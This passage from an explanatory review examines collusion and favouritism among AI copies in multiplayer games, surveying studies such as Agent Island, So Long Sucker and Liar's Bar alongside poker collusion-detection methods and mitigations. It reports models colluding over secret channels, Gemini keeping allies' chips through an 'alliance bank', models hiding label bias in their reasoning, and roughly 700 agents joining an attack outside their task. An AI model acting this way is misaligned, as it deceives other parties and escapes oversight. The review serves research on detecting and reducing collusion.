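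In each round, every player voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. The researchers then looked for clusters of players that agreed with each other and measured how closely these matched the model families. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match:

| Information given to players | Electing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
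| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The last row compares the clusters with the false names that the players saw. Without names, copies of the same model didn't cluster together, so a similar writing style was not enough to bring them together in these games. When players saw names, they formed factions around them, whether the names were true or false. This favouritism could just as easily benefit an outsider with a false name.

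Knowing that the others are copies doesn't always make a model more generous. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a public goods game, in which each player receives 10 points per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and is split equally among the players. In one experiment, four copies of a model played together. In some games they were told that the others were copies, and in the rest only that the others were AI agents. The players were copies in both cases, so any difference came from what they had been told.

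When instructed to put the common good first, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round if it knew it was facing copies. Llama 4 Maverick, when given selfish instructions, gave less if it knew this. The differences were statistically significant in 7 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. Several models also gave less in two-player games where the researchers falsely told them they faced themselves. The points in this game don't have a fixed total, so generosity helps everybody and doesn't come at an outsider's expense.

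### Favouring at no cost

In a constant-sum game, a player often has to give something up to help a copy, but a kingmaker can help without losing anything. Group labels seem to matter most when helping requires no sacrifice. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave 18 models arbitrary group labels and had them share points. The label alone had a large effect on some models when giving points to others took nothing from their own total, but the effect collapsed once they could keep the points for themselves.

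Chen found that observed behaviour had more influence. Models favoured whichever group they had seen members of their own group favour, and showed almost no favouritism after seeing everyone treated equally. The stronger models gave more weight to a player's own record than to what the group had done. A copy with no built-in loyalty to other copies might therefore still help one because of how it has seen copies behave.

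There is also evidence of favouritism when models judge written work. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which models preferred text by the same model or by others from the same family, and adds that models often don't mention bias caused by a label in their reasoning. The paper also discusses an incident outside any game, in which roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack that was not part of their task. Investigators reported that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, even at some risk to their own success. Commentators disagree about whether this was altruism, a commitment based on decision theory or a habit from training with other agents.

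*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tests kingmaking more directly. Seven language models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. The winner takes everything and the voters can no longer win, so their choice is pure kingmaking.

Murphy analysed 999 games with 49 models, using the final votes in which the two finalists came from different companies. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than other models were (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and a statistically insignificant 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists.

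An effect of this size can matter in a close vote. Suppose four of the five voters choose at random and the fifth supports a finalist from its own company 58.3% of the time instead of 50%. The fifth voter decides the result when the others split two against two, which happens in 3/8 of cases, so the finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%.

The models saw no company names, so Murphy's result doesn't depend on labels, but it doesn't show that voters recognized models from their own company either. Models from one company may find the same arguments persuasive or form alliances more easily earlier in the game. A researcher could test whether shared taste in arguments explains the result by having an unrelated model rewrite all the final speeches in one style while keeping their arguments. If voters still favored models from their own company, shared taste would be a more plausible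 explanation than recognition of a writing style. The same model also never appeared twice in a game, so voters could favor related models but not copies of themselves, and copies might behave differently.

### Four copies, or three copies and a human

So Long Sucker is a four-player game in which players need allies and eventually have to betray them, and only the last player left wins. In a 2026 write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the game's developer describes tables with and without outsiders: some had four different language models, and 16 games were played among four copies of Gemini 3 Flash.

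Gemini behaved very differently with other models than with copies of itself. With other models, it sometimes offered to keep an ally's chips in an "alliance bank" and then refused to return them. Its messages in those games mentioned the bank 23 times and taking turns, or "rotation", 12 times. Among copies, it never mentioned the bank but mentioned rotation 377 times, about 24 times per game. Each of the four copies won about a quarter of the games.

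The developer concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits weaker players. This is possible, but the two kinds of table also differed in the opponents' skill and in what the opponents said. Copies could cooperate without recognising each other. If one proposes taking turns, the others are likely to find the idea as attractive as it did, and their replies encourage more turn-taking. The even results are also weak evidence against a fixed alliance, because 16 games is a small sample and an alliance could favour different seats in different games.

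The developer then let people play against three language models. Humans won 88.4% of 605 completed games, far above the equal share of 25%. The table covers the most common line-ups:

| Language models at the table | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Kimi K2 | 207 | 92.8% |
| Three copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 88.0% |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 | 226 | 87.6% |
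| Kimi K2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 90 | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3 | 5 | 60.0% |

Humans won 91% of games against three copies and 86% against mixed tables, so if the copies tried to combine against the human, they failed. The developer takes such differences to mean that copies coordinate poorly, but the lowest human win rate comes from only five games, and most of the games against copies involved Kimi K2, one of the weaker models against humans. A fair comparison would need the same models at both kinds of table.

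The models' choice of victims also suggests that they were not allied. Across all these tables, 86% of the players they chose to harm after capturing a pile were other models, compared with the 67% expected from random choice among three opponents, two of them models. These attacks on each other left the human free to eliminate the survivors.

Private communication can give a pair the advantage that these models lacked. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studied Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players lay cards face down and the next player may challenge them. Four different models played each game, and after 20 games two of them could open a private channel. Once they did, they used most of their messages to reveal their cards, pick targets or promise not to challenge each other.

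With the channel, the partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7% and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other two players fell behind. This worked even though the partners weren't copies, because the channel gave them information that the other players didn't have. Two copies would need the same kind of advantage to exclude a third in the majority vote game.

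## How can favouritism between seats be measured and reduced?

To measure favouritism, a researcher has to find out how each seat's choices change the other seats' payoffs, and compare the result with what those seats would earn if no seat had favourites. The usual training score cannot reveal favouritism, because when copies of one policy fill every seat, their average payoff is the equal share however they treat each other. Win rates against older versions or other programs don't reveal it either, because they measure strength.

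### Four tests on a trained policy

The simplest test is to record payoffs by seat over many games. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, did this for a shortened form of three-player limit hold'em with two betting rounds. Self-play produced both ordinary strategies and colluding ones, which counted 90% of a partner's payoff as their own. Each line-up played a million hands without changing seats. Amounts are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

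| Who colludes | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Pair's gain from colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −95 | −182 | 276 | – |
| Seats 1 and 2 | −83 | −177 | 260 | 17 |
| Seats 1 and 3 | −299 | −283 | 582 | 101 |
| Seats 2 and 3 | −153 | −89 | 242 | 58 |

Seat 3 wins the most in every row because it acts last, even when the other two combine against it. The alliances are visible only in comparison with the first row. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that seats 1 and 2 were helping seat 3. In the third row, seat 1 loses three times as much as it would without colluding, but the alliance succeeds because seat 3 gains more than seat 1 gives up.

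Equal payoffs across seats don't rule out favouritism either, because in the repeated majority game a different copy can lose out each time. To detect this, a researcher would also have to group payoffs by earlier events, such as which copies paired up in the first round.

A replacement test measures influence more directly. The researcher swaps one seat's policy for a baseline and records how every seat's payoff changes. Take the three-person majority game, with seats 1 and 2 always naming each other and seat 3 choosing evenly. The baseline names each opponent half the time. Each entry below is the payoff with the original policy minus the payoff with the baseline:

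| Effect on | Seat 1's policy | Seat 2's policy | Seat 3's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | +1/8 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Seat 2 | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| Seat 3 | −5/8 | −5/8 | 0 |

Each partner helps the other four times as much as it helps itself, and seat 3 loses what both partners gain. Kingmaking has a different pattern. In the three-way duel where everybody shoots the lowest-numbered opponent, seat 1's rule doesn't change its own payoff compared with targeting at random, but it lowers seat 2's payoff by 4/21 and raises seat 3's by 4/21.

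The baseline should be about as skilled as the policy it replaces. If it plays badly, the original policy will seem to harm everyone else just by playing well. The victim's skill matters too. When Schlechtinger and colleagues repeated their rock-paper-scissors training with a random player in the victim's seat, the two partners' early advantage shrank, so part of it had probably come from the original victim being predictable.

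A seat-permutation test checks whether a preference follows a label. Suppose the policy in seat 1 always picks the player in seat 2. The researcher keeps the situation fixed but swaps the labels of the other two players in the network's input. If the policy has no favourite label, it picks each player as often as before. If it favours label 2, it now picks the player who used to have label 3. The test works only when the players are otherwise interchangeable, which rules out a game like Diplomacy, where swapping England and Turkey changes the position.

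The last test mixes copies from separate training runs. In a three-player game, two copies from run A could play with one from run B in every seating order, and the researcher could compare each A copy's effect on the other A copy with its effect on the B copy. Overall scores are not enough to show favouritism. The DORA runs in Diplomacy did badly against each other, but incompatible conventions could explain that without any alliance. Equal treatment across runs does not rule out favouritism either, because Goodman's separately trained learners could still recognise and help each other. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes a larger experiment that also mixes training runs, in which players start with policies from different random seeds and then choose how to adapt them.

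### The collusion table

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, developed a method that needs only records of games, with no access to the policies. Their collusion table has a row and a column for each player. The entry C(j, k) is the effect of player k's decisions on player j's payoff:

C(j, k) = sum over k's decisions of [Vⱼ after the decision − Vⱼ before it]

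Here Vⱼ is what player j would win on average if everybody followed a reference strategy from that point on. If k raises and j's expected winnings fall from 2 chips to −1, the raise adds −3 to the entry. A separate column collects the changes that come from the cards. In a zero-sum game every column adds up to zero, and if the seats are also symmetric, each row adds up to that player's payoff. This is their example for a single game:

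| Effect on | A's decisions | B's decisions | C's decisions | Chance | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals and scores require +1.)

C won this game through lucky cards, while A and B both lost, but A and B still helped each other through their decisions. Two scores measure this. The total impact score adds the four entries for A's and B's effects on themselves and each other, which gives −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score compares each player's effect on its partner with its effect on everyone else. A's effect on B exceeds its effect on C by 13, and B's effect on A exceeds its effect on C by 20, so the score is 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures. For a larger set of games, the researcher averages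 the tables.

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with known colluders, so they built 14 poker programs, seven types in a strong and a weak version. One pair of each strength colluded whenever they met. Others played normally or defensively, and some treated whoever sat to their left or right as a partner, to imitate poor players who help others by accident. Every group of three played a million hands. The reference strategy came from self-play in the ordinary game. The table adds each pair's joint winnings from Mazrooei's thesis:

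| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact | Joint winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 101 | 109 | 86 |
| Weak colluders | 39 | 45 | 24 |
| Strong and weak "help the right" | 38 | 120 | −29 |
| Strong "help the left" and "help the right" | 35 | 22 | 17 |
| Highest of the other 87 pairs | 9 | 5 | 39 |

The 95% confidence interval for a score is about ±15, so these four pairs stand out clearly. They also scored highest with a second reference strategy and when Mazrooei and colleagues used only a tenth of the hands. Winnings alone would have been a poor guide, because nine pairs of strong programs that weren't colluding with each other won more than the weak colluders did.

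The error in the third row is more serious than it may seem, because nobody tells the copies to collude in self-play, so an accidental alliance would be a real finding. But this pair lost 29 between them, while an ordinary strong program and an ordinary weak one won 12 together. The losing pair's high score counts only their own decisions and leaves out what the third player took from them, which must have been roughly 66.

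Another score in Mazrooei's thesis corrects this. It measures how much each member's decisions add to the pair's joint payoff and takes the smaller figure, so one-sided help doesn't count. Only four of the 91 pairs scored above zero, including both pairs of colluders but not the losing pair.

The method depends heavily on its reference strategy. Mazrooei also tried a reference strategy that always calls. With it, three ordinary players had entries between −359 and +572, when they should have been near zero. Most of the scores also failed to identify two colluders at a table of three. In another test, the weak colluders could only tell good cards from bad ones. They lost money despite colluding, and none of the scores detected them.

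Among copies, using the trained policy itself as the reference hides its favouritism, because the baseline already includes it. In the majority game with a fixed pair, for example, the reference predicts values of 1/2, 1/2 and −1 before anybody moves. Naming the usual partner changes none of these values, so every entry in the table is zero.

### When help is not favouritism

Position and skill can make one player's presence profitable for another, as the poker results show, and so can weakness. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which the leaders' ordinary method of recovering from errors happened to trigger cooperation that they could exploit, so the lowest-ranked programs appeared to be sacrificing themselves for the leaders. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when such simple triggers exist.

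A researcher who can run new games can test for favouritism by replacing players or permuting their seats, even if existing game records don't contain the necessary comparison. A program that helps anyone who makes a certain move will also help an unrelated player who makes it. If the program instead helps only certain seats or certain copies, the help will stop when the researcher changes who sits there.

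### Newer detection methods

In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) looked for cheating in an online shooting game where 20 teams fight until one remains. For each pair of opponents, they recorded how close together they started, how close they finished in the rankings, how often they met, and whether they had been teammates. They then used an isolation forest to pick out the most unusual pairs. This algorithm splits the data at random repeatedly, and unusual cases end up alone after fewer splits.

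The game's designers checked the 20 most suspicious pairs in each of two datasets. They judged 14 pairs in the first to be probable colluders and confirmed 16 in the second. Some flagged pairs finished more than 14 places apart, which is unusual but does not suggest collusion. Greige and colleagues therefore recommend that people review every case before punishing anyone. Their method would transfer badly to self-play, because copies always meet each other, and if every copy follows the same biased convention, the favouritism will not look unusual.

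*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one player's action helps predict another's. This measure gave a good indication of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the paper extends the method to poker. Among copies, the measure can miss favouritism or signal it where there is none. Two seats that always name each other have zero mutual information, because their actions never vary. Three copies that follow the same hidden coin in the majority vote game have the maximum mutual information possible with two choices, even though nobody loses.

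With language models, researchers can also look for collusion in the network's internal activity. Rose, Cullen and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained detectors on the internal activity of models instructed to collude in committee discussions. The best detectors separated collusion from honest play almost perfectly in a new task with hidden messages. They transferred only partly to settings where collusion had emerged without instructions, the case that matters for self-play.

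*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) looks for concepts that two agents share internally and the others don't. It requires all agents to be instances of one model, which suits copies, but it also assumes that honest agents have the same role. Two honest seats could share concepts just because their positions are similar. *Colosseum* (2026) measures the payoff advantage that a coalition obtains and also uses a language model to judge the messages. The payoff measure suits self-play better, since copies can ally without exchanging messages.

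### Removing or shuffling seat labels

Hiding seat labels, or shuffling them separately for each player, keeps copies in the majority game from settling on a fixed pair of seats. A developer can also build the network so that labels cannot matter, as *NfgTransformer* (2024) does with a network that reads a game's payoffs. The paper proves that if relabelling a deterministic network's input only relabels its output, the network must represent symmetric players' actions identically, apart from their order.

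This kind of constraint has drawbacks. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (Duan, Ma and Deng, 2023) studies networks that must ignore the names of actions. These networks generalise better from limited data, but they cannot find some equilibria. In one constructed game, every equilibrium they can find has a total payoff close to zero, although a much better equilibrium exists. The total payoff can't fall in a constant-sum game, but the constraint may still make two copies of a policy do worse against an outsider, for instance in the minority game, where the copies need to choose differently.

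The larger problem is that the rules often reveal the seat anyway. Diplomacy's map reveals it from the first turn, and a poker player must know the betting order to play well. In the three-way duel, the rule "shoot whoever fires next" uses no labels, but if everyone follows it, the first player wins 8/21 of the time, the second 4/21 and the third 9/21. Rotating the players would even out their results over many games, but whoever shot second would still win least often.

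A language model's writing can reveal which model wrote it. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* reports that altering the text reduces models' preference for their own outputs, but that this preference is difficult to eliminate entirely.

### Hiding who did what earlier

Retaliation and lasting partnerships depend on memory. If copies in the repeated majority game forget the previous round, they can no longer stay with an earlier partner. Each copy then loses 2.5 rounds in ten on average, whereas with memory one copy loses nearly all of them. Forgetting also removes the threat of retaliation that creates an alliance in the duel.

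However, *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that hiding rivals' actions may not be enough. Over 100 simulations, two pricing programs that could see only their own previous price still ended up closer to monopoly prices than to competitive ones. When one program was forced to undercut the other, it responded to its own low price by cutting further for a while, which reduced its profit. It had learned to punish itself for undercutting, which removed the incentive to try it. This market isn't constant-sum, but the result shows that a policy can use its own past actions to sustain a convention that hiding other players' actions was meant to prevent.

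Memory is also hard to remove, because chip counts and army sizes show who has gained and lost, and a good player needs the information carried by bets within a hand. A developer can more easily hide earlier hands, but this does not prevent a fixed pairing by seat, which requires no memory.

### Adding separately trained opponents

Opponents from other training runs don't share the copies' private conventions, so a policy that relies on those conventions will score lower against them, and training with them will tend to change it. These opponents may also attack vulnerable seats that copies leave alone, so the policy can learn to defend those seats. Diplodocus's success among humans is related evidence, but Bakhtin and colleagues didn't measure favouritism.

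Courthoud offers more direct evidence that learning together can sustain collusion. A pricing program retrained against a frozen, colluding partner found a more profitable strategy that exploited the partner, but retraining against a competitive partner brought no improvement. Courthoud proposes this difference as a test for collusion. The test would miss the fixed pair in the majority game, however, because each partner already earns 1/2, the most any player can get, and retraining cannot raise that.

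New opponents can also make favouritism worse, since two copies can both gain by working together against an outsider. A safer design would seat only one learning copy per game, with opponents from several different runs. That copy would have no other copy to favour, although it could still ally with an opponent.

### Keeping each copy's payoff separate

A reward that includes a partner's payoff builds an alliance into training. Mazrooei varied the share of the partner's payoff included in the reward in poker and measured a colluding pair's average gain over the three seatings. The gain was 4 at a 30% share, barely more than chance could explain. It rose to 10 at 50% and 59 at 90%, then fell slightly at 99%. Removing the partner's payoff from the reward is therefore worthwhile, although a small share had little effect in this game.

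Giving each seat its own payoff doesn't prevent alliances that benefit every member, such as the pair in the majority game. It also doesn't stop one seat's experience from changing another's choices through shared parameters. Developers may therefore have to change the game itself. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues give a general definition of collusion between learning agents and report that three such changes reduce it.

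*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* considers sanctions, rewards for whistleblowers and audits, and names attribution as an open problem. Responsibility is easier to assign when the seats are copies, because the same parameters made every choice. But penalising one seat's behaviour also changes how the policy plays in the other seats, so the developer would need to measure every seat again after applying the penalty.

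Separate payoffs don't reduce favouritism in kingmaking, because the kingmaker's own payoff doesn't depend on whom it favours. An entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play, can make that choice random, but it can also make an alliance more stable.
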